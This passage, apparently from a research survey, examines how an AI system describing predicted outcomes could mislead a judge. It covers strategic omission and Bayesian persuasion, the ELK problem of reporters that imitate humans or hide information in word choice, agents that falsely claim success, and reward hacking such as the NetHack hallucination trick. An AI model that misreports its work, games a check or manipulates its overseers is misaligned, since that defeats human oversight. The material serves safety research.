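Language models don't behave like these senders by default. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models the sender's role in 39,569 calls and told them the true value, the bias and the payoffs. The models mostly stated the true value plus the bias, such as 0.62 for a true value of 0.5, rather than becoming vague. At the largest bias, 0.12, their messages carried about 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference. When told how many intervals the equilibrium has, however, the reasoning models gave a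 correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, so they can be strategically vague when prompted.

The models gained nothing by exaggerating, partly because the researchers had fitted the receiver, a statistical procedure, to other messages and their true values, so it could subtract the constant. A judge without such records might accept 0.62 as the true value.

*Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) also found that models reveal too much. In a game where a group must identify an impostor without giving away a secret, the language-model players usually identified the impostor but failed to conceal the secret. Neither study trained its models to win approval, and such training could change this behavior.

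### When silence gives a describer away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately considered a sender that can withhold facts but cannot lie, because the receiver can verify its statements. A suspicious receiver can then learn everything the sender knows.

Suppose a plan drops between 0 and 100 needy patients, with each number equally likely, and the describer can either prove the number or omit it. If the judge took an omitted number to be the average, 50, every describer with a lower number would prove it. Only plans with 50 or more would then omit the number, so the judge should take an omission to mean about 75. Describers with numbers between 50 and 75 would then gain by proving theirs. This continues until the judge takes an omission to mean 100. Economists call this unravelling.

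The hospital judge could use this by rejecting every plan whose description doesn't prove that no needy patient loses a place. Its average would rise to 0.96 per plan in the 4% example, the same as with full detail, even if the describer cared only about approval. The judge would treat vague statements the same as silence. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) defines a verifiable message as a set of possible states that includes the real one. "Some entries were reclassified" is verifiable in this sense, and a suspicious judge would assume the worst outcome consistent with it.

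To detect an omission, the judge has to identify which facts should be present. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart that shows a lower lifetime cost for one model. A buyer can ask why the chart leaves out reliability only if they know that furnaces differ in it. Unravelling, in which sellers disclose everything because buyers assume the worst about whatever is withheld, therefore can't reveal moral considerations that are missing from the judge's checklist.

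It also fails when the describer may not know the answer. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, wanted to explain why managers often keep quiet about information such as earnings forecasts. As *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarizes Dye's mechanism, some senders have no evidence and can't prove that they have none, so a sender with bad news can pretend to be one of them.

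Let k be the share of cases in which the hospital describer knows whether a plan drops needy patients. It reports only good news, so it says nothing about a share 1 − 0.96k of all plans, including all the harmful ones.

| Share of cases in which the describer knows | Harmful share of the silent cases | Best response to silence | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | Reject | 0.96 |
| 50% | 7.7% | Reject | 0.48 |
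| 10% | 4.4% | Accept | 0.16 |

When the describer knows the outcome half the time, the judge still rejects every case where the describer is silent, including many clean plans that nobody had checked. When the describer knows the outcome less than a sixth of the time, the judge should accept silent cases, so the describer can hide every removal it foresees without having the plan rejected.

If a current predictor omits an outcome, ignorance is a plausible explanation, because the models in GlobeBench rarely predicted changes that an action did not name. Better predictors would make this explanation less plausible, so they could improve honesty as well as accuracy.

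*Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) notes that disclosure costs can also prevent unravelling. A three-sentence limit has a similar effect, because it gives even an honest describer a reason to leave things out. The paper also discusses senders that influence what they learn. A system that gains from approval might do best not to simulate what happens to the removed patients.

Scepticism can also be mistaken. In *Four Bridges* (2026), language models played a game in which only one agent knew which room was fatal. In 79 runs where that agent behaved honestly, many of the others voiced doubt about its warnings, including 84% of the Claude Opus 5 agents. Of the agents that voiced doubt, 44% entered the fatal room, compared with 21% of those that did not. The judge in Grossman and Milgrom's argument believes what the describer proves and distrusts what it leaves out, whereas these agents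 had only another agent's word, and many distrusted a true warning. A prompt that only tells a judge to be sceptical might produce the same mistake.

### Choosing the reporting rule in advance

A sender can sometimes commit to a reporting rule before it knows the facts. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed that such a sender can gain even if the receiver knows the rule, knows why the sender chose it and reasons perfectly. Their example is a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run and must report the full result.

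The same numbers work for hospital plans. Suppose that 30% of plans are safe and the judge approves a plan when it is at least 50% confident that the plan is safe. With no information it approves nothing, and with full information it approves the safe 30%. The describer's best rule is to give a favourable report on every safe plan and on three-sevenths of the unsafe ones. Favourable reports then cover

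0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

of all plans. Half of these are safe, which is just enough for approval. The describer has doubled the approval rate, and the judge has gained nothing: it is right about 70% of plans, the same as if it had rejected them all unread.

The judge's average confidence across all reports must equal the 30% it started with. Under the best rule, the describer sends a favourable report 60% of the time, which raises the judge's confidence to 50%, and an unfavourable one 40% of the time, which lowers it to 0%. The average is then 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow give a general method for finding such rules. They plot the describer's payoff against the judge's confidence, then draw the lowest concave curve that never falls below the plot. In this case the payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at 50% confidence, so the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at 0% to 1 at 50%.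 Its height at 30% is 0.6, the highest approval rate the describer can achieve.

Such a rule doesn't require randomness or false statements. The describer could always report truthfully whether any patient will complain. This report has the same effect if no one complains under any of the safe plans, and no one complains under three-sevenths of the unsafe plans because the dropped patients never learn what happened. A standard template can therefore be persuasive if someone chose its headings for the approvals they produce.

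The describer can get fewer harmful plans approved when each one loses the judge more. A hospital judge that gains 1 from a clean plan and loses 20 from a harmful one needs at least 20 clean plans for each harmful one among those it approves. If 10% of plans hide removals, the describer can get all the clean plans and 45% of the harmful ones approved. The judge then averages 0, the same as if it had rejected every plan. If only 4% hide removals, the judge would approve every plan without further information, so the describer does best by revealing nothing.

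Language models can find rules of this kind in ordinary prose. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) combined language models with a game-solving algorithm and applied them to recommendation letters, courtroom exchanges and law enforcement. The system reproduced the classic theoretical results and found effective strategies in longer conversations.

### Which assumptions fit a trained model

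A predictor that developers train only for accuracy has no stake in the verdict, so these strategic models don't apply to it. A search over its plans can still do harm. If training rewards the predictor for the judge's approval, it acquires something like a stake. The same can happen if developers try many prompts for the describer and keep the one that gets the most plans approved. This selection favours persuasive descriptions even if the model has no intention to persuade.

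Hasani Balyani and colleagues argue that cheap talk is the right model for AI advisers, which write after seeing the facts and can't commit to a rule that outsiders can verify. This is true of a single reply, but when a model's weights and prompt stay fixed, its reporting rule is in effect set before any case arises. Developers can study that rule by testing the model on thousands of known cases. This is close to the commitment that Kamenica and Gentzkow assume.

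Their other assumption, that the judge knows the rule, is less realistic. A judge that sees one description at a time may not know that "no complaints" is also used for many unsafe plans, and it could then do worse than with no description. Developers could give the judge error rates from past cases, but those rates would be wrong if the describer behaved differently in tests than in use.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* covers an intermediate case, in which a report follows the official rule only with some probability and otherwise contains whatever the describer likes. Suppose the official rule is complete honesty and 30% of plans are safe. The judge should approve plans with favourable reports if the describer departs from the rule in at most three-sevenths of cases. Beyond that point, favourable reports are too unreliable to act on, and the judge should reject even the safe plans.

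The disclosure argument applies only where something can check the description. Before the action, there is no real outcome, so the description has to be checked against the predicted state. Software can confirm the number of names on a predicted waiting list, but it can't easily confirm that no one who left the list was still in need. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers cases between cheap talk and verifiable disclosure, where a sender can misreport but is penalized for it. These cases may best fit a model whose training penalized false statements more reliably than omissions.

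All of these models also need a list of possible states. In a LessWrong discussion of *Bayesian persuasion*, one participant suggested listing only considerations relevant to a particular question, but still expected that defining the possible states would be practically impossible in most cases. The states are probably easier to define for "Does anyone who needs an operation lose their place?" than for "Is this outcome acceptable?"

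### Eliciting latent knowledge

The judge would not have to rely on a chosen description if the predictor answered questions about its predictions truthfully. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) for the Alignment Research Center, explains why it is difficult to train a model to do this.

Their example is the SmartVault, an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system searches for actions whose footage looks good to them. Some of these actions may be too complicated for people to follow. Such actions could replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one.

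The predicted footage would be correct, because the camera would show a diamond. The footage is also the outcome description, so this is a case of description loss, and searching for good-looking footage makes such loss more likely. Christiano and colleagues accept that more cameras would help, but they don't want safety to depend on staying ahead of a system that searches for ways around the cameras.

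"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" argues that the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, or it could not predict the later footage so well. The paper therefore considers adding a "reporter", a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answers.

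At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's results into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions. In every simple case the person would be right, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training error. They disagree only when a plan would fool people, which is when the answer matters most. If people mislabel some training cases, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

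In the hospital example, a reporter might be asked whether anyone who still needs an operation loses their place. The direct translator says yes. The human simulator says no if a person reading the predicted records would mistake the removed entries for duplicates. Its answer could be fluent, specific and responsive, but the judge would learn nothing beyond what the records already suggested.

Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to get better training data and found a possible failure in each:

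- A person could operate the vault, tamper with it in ways that fool other people, and then label what really happened. A reporter could still pass by making the best possible inference with human concepts, and it would miss tampering that relies on physics no human understands.
- AI assistants could teach people more about the world. But training may give a predictor knowledge more cheaply than anyone can explain it. A model that predicts how proteins fold, for instance, may cost much less to train than one that can also explain why.
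- People could adopt the predictor's own model of the world. That model might not contain anything that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber".

They think that even AI debate, if it worked well, would leave the problem unsolved in the worst case.

The report claims only that these failures are possible. It considers it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would learn to answer hard ones honestly, since translating what the predictor has already inferred may be the most natural way to answer. It looks for a method that would work even in the worst case because methods tested on weaker systems could stop working soon after AI surpasses people. In practice, the likelihood of getting a human simulator depends largely on whether it is easier to learn than direct translation. A predictor trained on human writing may represent "patient" and "operation" much as people do, which would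 make direct translation easier, but it has also learned a great deal about what people would conclude, which could make simulating them easier.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas. According to *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but found no method that survived every counterexample. Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. But a bad reporter could pass by using the internal state to choose at random among stories that fit the footage. Others proposed rewarding answers that help another AI system with some task. A reporter could then encode useful information in its choice of words while the plain meaning of its answers stayed false.

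In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues agree that planning directly on a predictor's output probably requires access to what it knows, but they argue that other uses may be safe without it. They compare a language model's training text to camera footage. The model learns to predict what would appear in the text people collect, and users can ask it to assume only things that could appear there. On this view, a language world model trained on hospital records predicts what the records would contain. Choosing plans by such predictions is the kind of planning that Hubinger and colleagues exclude as unsafe.

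Later experiments on getting truthful answers without reliable human labels have had mixed results. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used two Llama 3.1 models to test methods that train on easy questions and methods that use no labels. Most methods picked up whichever feature stood out most. On a set of political statements, they tended to detect political leaning instead of truth, although the prompt clearly asked for truth. When the task was to spot malicious sequences of computer commands, the methods without labels did poorly even with balanced training data, and often did worse when malicious examples were rare. No method did well on all the challenges.

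These models are small by 2026 standards, and Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their datasets are unrealistic. They also point out that people most need such methods when they have no correct answers to check against, so a failure could go unnoticed. Such a method might find a prominent feature like "what a person would believe" instead of the truth.

In 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped to make significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. It later began studying the inner workings of networks, including a formal study of hidden backdoors. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) describes the current plan, which is to find step-by-step explanations of why a network performs well in training and use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere. Such an explanation might show that a model tells the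 truth only when it believes it is in training.

The plan assumes that everything a network does has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network. Christiano thinks the first is very likely but gives the second less than even odds. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critic doubts that the method would reliably explain a model's scheming without also spending effort on countless irrelevant details. An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the group now has much clearer answers to most such questions. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

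## Experiments on the form and detail of descriptions

Developers have to decide what the judge reads as long as nobody can make a predictor truthfully report everything it knows. They can test a choice by showing the judge the same outcome in different ways and comparing the verdicts. Most of these experiments use finished runs, in which an AI agent has already attempted a task. Nobody has to predict those outcomes, so a wrong verdict comes from the description or the judge, unless the human label is mistaken.

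### Describing only what changed

*Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024), an early study that involved predictions, aimed to help web agents foresee mistakes such as buying a non-refundable ticket twice. It first tested whether knowing the outcomes helps, using 100 tasks from WebArena, a set of test websites. GPT-4o chose the right action from ten options 53% of the time when given only the current page, and 73% of the time when also given the page each action would produce.

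Chae and colleagues gave two reasons not to train a model to predict the full text of the next page. An action such as opening a menu changes only a small part of a page, so the model mostly learns to copy the old one. The text is also long, averaging about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) even as an accessibility tree, a simplified outline of a page's elements that is much shorter than the page code. An ordinary summary of the next page would be shorter still, but it could mostly repeat what was on the old page.

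They therefore built training descriptions from the difference between two pages:

1. A matching algorithm pairs each element of the old page with its closest counterpart on the new one, keeping the total mismatch as small as possible.
2. A program turns the result into a list of updated, deleted and added elements.
3. A language model rewrites the list as prose that highlights the important differences.

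A small Llama model learned to predict this prose from the task, the current page and the proposed action. A second small model then scored each action from the same inputs plus the predicted change.

The program's list would be valuable to the hospital judge because it records every removed name, whether or not anyone thinks the removal matters. The risk comes in the last step, when a language model decides which differences are important. A description of changes also omits harmful facts that stay the same, such as a pre-ticked box, but this judge could still find them on the current page.

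Chae and colleagues tested variants of their agent on 200 WebArena tasks.

| What the judge read besides the task, current page and action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.0% |
| Change predicted by GPT-4o-mini without training | 17.5% |
| Full next page, predicted by a trained model | 14.5% |
| Change predicted by a trained model | 22.0% |

Predicting the full page gave a worse result than predicting nothing. The experiment doesn't establish why, because it changed both what the predictor learned and what the judge read. Chae and colleagues think the predictor had trouble capturing the important changes among so much repeated text, which would be prediction error. The judge may also have overlooked the changes in a long page. Computing the list of differences from the predicted full page and showing the judge only that list could separate the two explanations. The samples are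 also small. The best agent completed 44 tasks and the agent without predictions completed 36, a difference that could be due to chance.

They also sorted 50 faulty predictions by type. In 42%, the model had made up things that would not be on the page, such as products the shop doesn't sell. Another 26% showed a poor grasp of how web pages work, and 24% were correct but too generic, like the prediction that the user would see "a comprehensive layout of various order-related functionalities". This is abstraction, since the phrase fits the page whether or not it offers a way to cancel an order.

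### Screenshots, page structure or both

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs by four web agents for *AgentRewardBench*. Experts recorded whether each run succeeded, whether the agent did anything unnecessary that might have side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating itself. Twelve language-model judges assessed the same runs. None reached 70% precision, the share of runs a judge called successful that the experts also called successful. With the best judge, GPT-4o reading an accessibility tree, three in ten approved runs were failures.

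Lù and colleagues gave a GPT-4o mini judge the final page in different forms to see how form affected its verdicts. In the table, recall is the share of true cases that the judge found.

| Final page shown as | Success: precision | Success: recall | Side effects: precision | Side effects: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not shown | 60.7% | 73.9% | 7.2% | 76.4% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 7.2% | 70.8% |
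| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 6.6% | 31.9% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 6.5% | 31.9% |

Lù and colleagues conclude that the extra information in the last row distracted the judge. The evidence for this is modest, because adding the tree to the screenshot lowered precision by 2.4 points but raised recall by 3.4, and the experiment used one small model.

More surprisingly, the judge's precision was less than four points below its best even when it had no view of the page, because it could rely on the agent's own account. That account in effect served as the description, and it was sometimes false. One agent was asked to open the product in the second row and second column but opened an item from the first row and wrote that it had found the right one. A judge without the screenshot repeated the claim. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then declared success, and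 the judge agreed.

More detail would not have prevented every error. In one case, a user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal, and the agent put it in the basket and stopped. The judge had the evidence it needed but misread it, and wrote that the agent had purchased the cereal.

The side-effect columns matter most for a predictive guardrail. Hiding the page more than doubled the share of side effects the judge found, but only because the judge raised more than twice as many flags. Precision stayed at about 7% throughout, so the flags were no more reliable without the page, and about 13 in 14 of them were wrong.

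The experts' labels contain errors too. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 of the benchmark's apparently successful runs and rejected 8. In one of the rejected runs, the agent had to find an item illustrated with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot. If such errors are common, the judges' true precision is lower than the benchmark reports.

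### Captions in place of the screen

A judge that reads only text needs a written description of the screen. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how much accuracy a judge loses by relying on one. They trained Qwen-VL-chat, a small open model that can read images, on 1,263 screenshots with detailed descriptions. This captioner described the last screen of each run, and a text-only model judged the run from the caption, the agent's actions and the user's instruction. The table shows how often each judge agreed with WebArena's own tests, or with human judges for tasks on Android phones.

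| Judge | WebArena | Android |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, reading the screenshot | 80.6% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4, reading the caption | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Mixtral, reading the caption | 74.4% | 92.9% |
| Qwen-VL-chat, reading the screenshot | 68.0% | 70.2% |

GPT-4 judged as accurately from captions as its image-reading version did, or nearly so. The small vision model judged poorly, but its descriptions were useful to a better judge. Pan and colleagues examined a sample of only 30 wrong verdicts per judge. They attributed about 10% of these, or about three per judge, to information missing from the captions and 50–70% to bad reasoning.

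Lù and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4o as both captioner and judge. Overall precision was nearly the same with captions (67.7%) as with screenshots (67.6%), but the effect varied by type of task. Captions raised precision from 59.3% to 66.7% on a set of complex office tasks and lowered it from 61.2% to 56.0% on tasks designed to require visual reasoning. A captioner could easily omit a visual detail that the task depends on, such as the width of a television's frame when the user has asked for the widest one.

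They also tested a judge that read a summary of the changes from page to page. Llama 3.3 wrote the summary and rated the run from 1 to 5, and its precision was only 52.5%, against 67.7% when the same model read the final accessibility tree. The prompts and scoring also differed, so the summary may not account for the whole gap. Still, a list of changes seems better suited to choosing the next action than to judging a finished job, because the judge has to determine whether the final state meets the request and may have to reconstruct that state from a long list of changes.

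Pan and colleagues did not tell the captioner what the user had asked for, because when they did, it more often described things that would have been relevant to the task but were not on the screen. But a describer that doesn't know the judge's question will leave out facts that bear on it. The summarizers that He and colleagues studied did know the question, and the larger ones worked well, so better models may be more reliable when given the question. In the hospital example, developers who ask the describer to report on dropped patients should also check its answer against the predicted list.

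### Faults that the judge cannot see

The side-effect results raise a general problem, because a judge that flags many faulty runs may have detected the faults or may flag many runs whether or not they are faulty. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a test to distinguish these two cases.

An agent handles refund requests at a simulated customer-service desk. It must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm eligibility, refund the exact amount or pass the case on, and then reply. A fixed script carries out 100 runs without error. A program then makes one edit to a clean run, such as deleting the eligibility check, and replays the rest. This produces 300 faulty runs, each with a known fault and paired with the clean run it came from.

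Four of the six fault types leave the reply to the customer unchanged. A judge that reads only the request and the reply therefore receives exactly the same text for the faulty run and its twin. By the argument about identical descriptions, it can't distinguish them. Mohammadi uses these cases as a control with a known answer and measures

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean twins flagged

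Mohammadi calls Δ "paired discrimination". It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that reacts the same way to faulty and clean runs. The table compares two judges that both use Qwen2.5, an open model with 14 billion parameters. One read only the request and reply, while the other read the whole run and was told to check each step.

| Fault | Reply only: flagged | Reply only: Δ | Every step: flagged | Every step: Δ |
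|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of the policy | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Requested the policy for an invented product code | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Skipped the eligibility check | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunded the wrong amount | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Stopped before finishing | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

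The reply-only judge flagged three-quarters of the skipped checks (second column) because it tended to flag refunds, whether or not a check had been skipped. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of 50 clean runs where the order was too old, non-refundable or someone else's. Skipped checks and wrong amounts occur only where a refund is due, so they appeared to be the easiest faults to catch. In October, with the same prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the judge flagged only 20–26% of the four invisible fault types, and Δ was zero both times.

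The usual score, the percentage of faults a judge finds, can be badly misleading. A smaller judge with 8 billion parameters scored 99% because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one.

The judge that checked each step flagged none of the 100 clean runs, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. Its advantage might have come from its instruction rather than from what it read, so Mohammadi varied the two separately. Telling a judge that saw only the reply to check each step could not help with the four fault types invisible in the reply. When a judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, Δ on those types was 0.69. It still flagged every refund made without a check or for the wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order instead of the policy. The judge needed the detail to catch these faults, and for the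 less obvious ones it also needed an instruction to use that detail. Similarly, a judge that sees a hospital's full waiting list but is asked only whether waits will fall could overlook the removals.

Even the step-checking judge mostly missed invented promises. In one run, the reply ended with a claim that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, which appeared nowhere in the record. The judge approved all six steps and declared the run correct. Of the four invented sentences tested, it caught one about a voucher in 8 of 8 tries, but caught the other three only once in 42 tries combined. A majority vote over three samples did no better, because most misses occurred in all three samples.

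The advantage of seeing every step may also be smaller for faults that agents make on their own. Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 handle 60 requests, and an automatic checker found faults in 13, all cases where the agent stopped too soon. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of these, along with 4 of the 47 runs that passed the checker. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, but also 18 of the 47. The sample is too small to rank the judges, but the results don't repeat the perfect scores in the table. Steps are also unusually easy to assess at a support desk with a written procedure. The automatic judges in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* agreed with people less about an agent's process than about its outcome, since assessing a process is more subjective.

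### Judges that guess what a caption leaves out

When a description omits the answer to a question, a judge can guess or say that the answer is missing. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CapProbe*, show how much this choice affects the score. They had 13 models describe 346 images in detail, and wrote 25,650 multiple-choice questions about what the images contain. A language model then answered the questions from the descriptions alone. Each question had four possible answers and a fifth option for facts that the description did not mention. Choosing the fifth option counted as incorrect in the overall score.

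Three different judges read the same captions from the three best describers, with these results:

| Captions written by | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.7% | 43.3% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 63.1% | 38.5% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 61.9% | 38.1% | 73.1% |

The describers rank in the same order in every column, but scores for the same captions differ by up to 36 points. Huang and colleagues attribute most of this to how readily each judge chooses the fifth option. That explanation is plausible. With Gemini's captions, Qwen3-32B declined to answer 26.3% of the questions. If it had guessed at random instead, its score would have risen to about 75%. To match Llama's 78%, it would have had to guess right 36% of the time, which is possible for a model that knows what scenes usually look like. Qwen3-8B, however, seems to have declined many questions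 that Qwen3-32B could answer from the same text, so a judge may fail to use a fact that the caption contains.

A judge can score well by guessing and still fail as a safety check. Suppose the hospital description gives only the average wait, and the judge has to say whether anyone who needs an operation loses their place. If 4% of plans hide removals, a judge that always guesses "no" is right 96% of the time but never catches one. If the judge answers "not stated" instead, the developers at least know to ask for more information, though they still have to decide what to do in the meantime. *VeriCUA* (2026) counts an abstention as a failed run in its tests of automatic judges for computer tasks. Doing the same here would be cautious, but it would reject good plans with incomplete descriptions.

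Omissions were a much bigger problem in the captions than errors. When Qwen3-32B answered a question, it was right 93–94% of the time, whichever model had written the caption. The share of questions it answered ranged from 36% with GPT-4o's captions to 74% with Gemini's. The split between omissions and errors depends on the judge, and Gemini helped to write the questions, which may have favoured its captions.

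Longer captions usually contained more answers, but the number of answers grew more slowly than the length. Gemini used 561 tokens per image and GPT-5.5 used 222, yet Gemini's captions supported less than one and a half times as many correct answers. Qwen3.5-397B slightly outscored a smaller model in its family, though its captions were a quarter shorter. All the describers did well on the general type of scene and poorly on counts and fine attributes. A describer with the same strengths and weaknesses would reliably mention that a hospital has a waiting list, but might omit how many names had come off it.

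### Rewards learned from captions

Developers can also train an agent on a judge's verdicts, which rewards the agent for producing events whose descriptions read well. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) did this with NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon and fights monsters. On 10–20% of screens, the game shows a short message, such as "The door opens." Llama 2 read pairs of these messages and chose the one it preferred from each, without seeing the map, the player's health or the action that led to the message. A smaller network learned from these choices to score messages, and the agent trained by trial and error to earn high scores. A message earned less each time it recurred in a game, which discouraged the agent from repeating the same event.

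An agent trained only on the messages achieved a higher game score than one trained directly on the score. It also survived longer and killed more monsters. The captions were crude, but they recorded many of the events that matter for playing well.

One task had a separate reward for reaching the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Agents trained on the task reward and the message reward together succeeded in about 30% of games, although earlier methods had made no real progress without human demonstrations. But when Klissarov and colleagues watched the agent play, they found that it almost never left the first level. It waited for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters, so the agent stayed near a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the oracle, and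 the software recorded a success.

The faulty check was in the task reward, which relied on how a nearby character appeared on screen, so the captions are not directly to blame. The message reward was not designed to encourage hallucination, yet an agent trained on the task reward alone never found the trick, perhaps because it couldn't survive long enough. Klissarov and colleagues use the term "misalignment by composition" for cases like this, where two rewards that lead to acceptable behaviour separately can lead to unacceptable behaviour together. The case resembles the SmartVault, where a search finds actions that make the camera show a diamond. Rewording Llama's prompt without much changing its meaning produced an agent that went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle. Agents still completed the task, though less often, when only successes without hallucination counted.

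Another result from Klissarov and colleagues shows a weakness that does come from reading captions alone. They made a version of the reward that favoured going deeper into the dungeon, and one of its most preferred messages was "You can see again." The game shows this message when a player's blindness ends, but a judge that reads only the message can't weigh the recovery against the earlier blindness. The reward therefore gave an agent some incentive to blind itself, though they don't report any that did.

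Newer models exploit incomplete checks in other settings. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found that models trained on reasoning tasks learned to satisfy an automatic verifier without doing the reasoning the tasks were meant to require. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that answer questions about a diagram without using the diagram. If the reward depends only on the final text, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful reading. One remedy in the survey requires the model to describe the image first, and the description must pass a separate check. The predictor in Qwen-AgentWorld that learned to praise its own work is closer to the hospital case, because a language model rated that predictor's output directly.

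### When more detail helps

More detail helps when it includes the fact that decides the verdict and the judge looks for that fact. It can hurt when the judge has to find the fact among a lot of irrelevant material. Developers of web-agent judges have therefore tried to filter the evidence. According to *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), judges that see only the last screenshot miss important steps, while a full set of screenshots can exceed what a model can read. Its method, WebJudge, lists the task's requirements, scores each screenshot for relevance, and shows the judge only the screenshots that score above a threshold, along with the list of actions. *StructAgent* (2026) used this design with a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, which agreed with human labels on 129 of 150 runs, wrongly passing 7 and wrongly failing 14.

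A model that selects evidence can leave out the decisive fact. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested a judge that picks the steps most likely to contain evidence and can retrieve more screenshots if those steps aren't enough. It matched human verdicts on 95 of 120 tasks. A program written to check the exact state of the application matched them on 113, partly because it could tell a finished task from an unfinished one that looked almost the same on screen.

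Such programs can check only facts that someone specified in advance, and they can be too rigid. The rule-based checks that Lù and colleagues examined missed 44% of successful runs. One rejected a correct answer because the agent wrote "Acadia National Park" in a full sentence.

For the hospital plan, it would make sense for a program to compare the predicted waiting list with the current one and report every removed name. The judge could then read the reasons for those removals, with an explicit instruction to look for patients who still need care. The predictor would have to output the list itself, because a paragraph about the list would give the program nothing to compare.

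## Experiments on what the predictor is trained to report

Developers can also shape descriptions when they train the predictor, by choosing which ones to reward. They might reward a description for matching what happened, for distinguishing the result of one action from the result of another, or for leading a judge to the right verdict. The choice matters most when the description is short, because the predictor then has to learn which few facts to include.

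### Matching the real outcome

The usual method compares the predicted next state with the real one. It works well where states are short and follow fixed rules. *From Word to World* (2025) trained open models on recorded steps from two text games. The models predicted the next state with 99% accuracy in a game about household chores and 98% in one about science experiments. On a benchmark of software tools, whose output varies much more, they reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only 49%.

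Any such score needs a rule for what counts as a match. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of predictors that write text, notes that a good prediction has no standard definition. The simplest rule compares strings of characters, so "400 names added" would count as close to "400 names removed". Comparing meanings avoids that mistake, but according to the survey, two states can be close in meaning and still lead to different decisions. A forecast that got the hospital's waits, staffing and costs right but left out the removals could score well under either rule. *MemWM* (2026) also found that surface scores can hide errors in the facts that affect behaviour, and it compares predicted states fact by fact instead.

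A predictor may drop details that its reward does not require. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) rewards predictions for being close to the true next state. Its model learned to describe the meaning of the next state but stopped giving the numbers that identify particular objects in the household game. This omission is harmless when the task can use any drawer, but a hospital would need to know which patient's operation had been cancelled.

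Some methods reward a prediction for its effect on the agent instead. In one that the survey describes, a fixed model π computes how likely the agent's recorded next action a would be after the predicted state ŝ and after the true state s. The predictor's reward is

−|log π(a | ŝ) − log π(a | s)|

It is highest, at 0, when the two probabilities are equal. This resembles the definition of a sufficient description, with the agent's next action in place of the verdict. But if the agent would act the same way whether or not patients had lost their places, the predictor has no incentive to report the loss. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) makes the related point that when a method keeps the fragments of an observation that best support the agent's next response, its selection doesn't estimate whether the agent will eventually succeed.

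*Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) has the agent state what it understands and what it is unsure about, then builds the training targets from those statements. In text-only environments, with models from the Qwen family, this consistently beat training on the next observation. But the agent can only state uncertainties it recognizes, so the targets might never include whether a waiting list had shrunk for the wrong reason.

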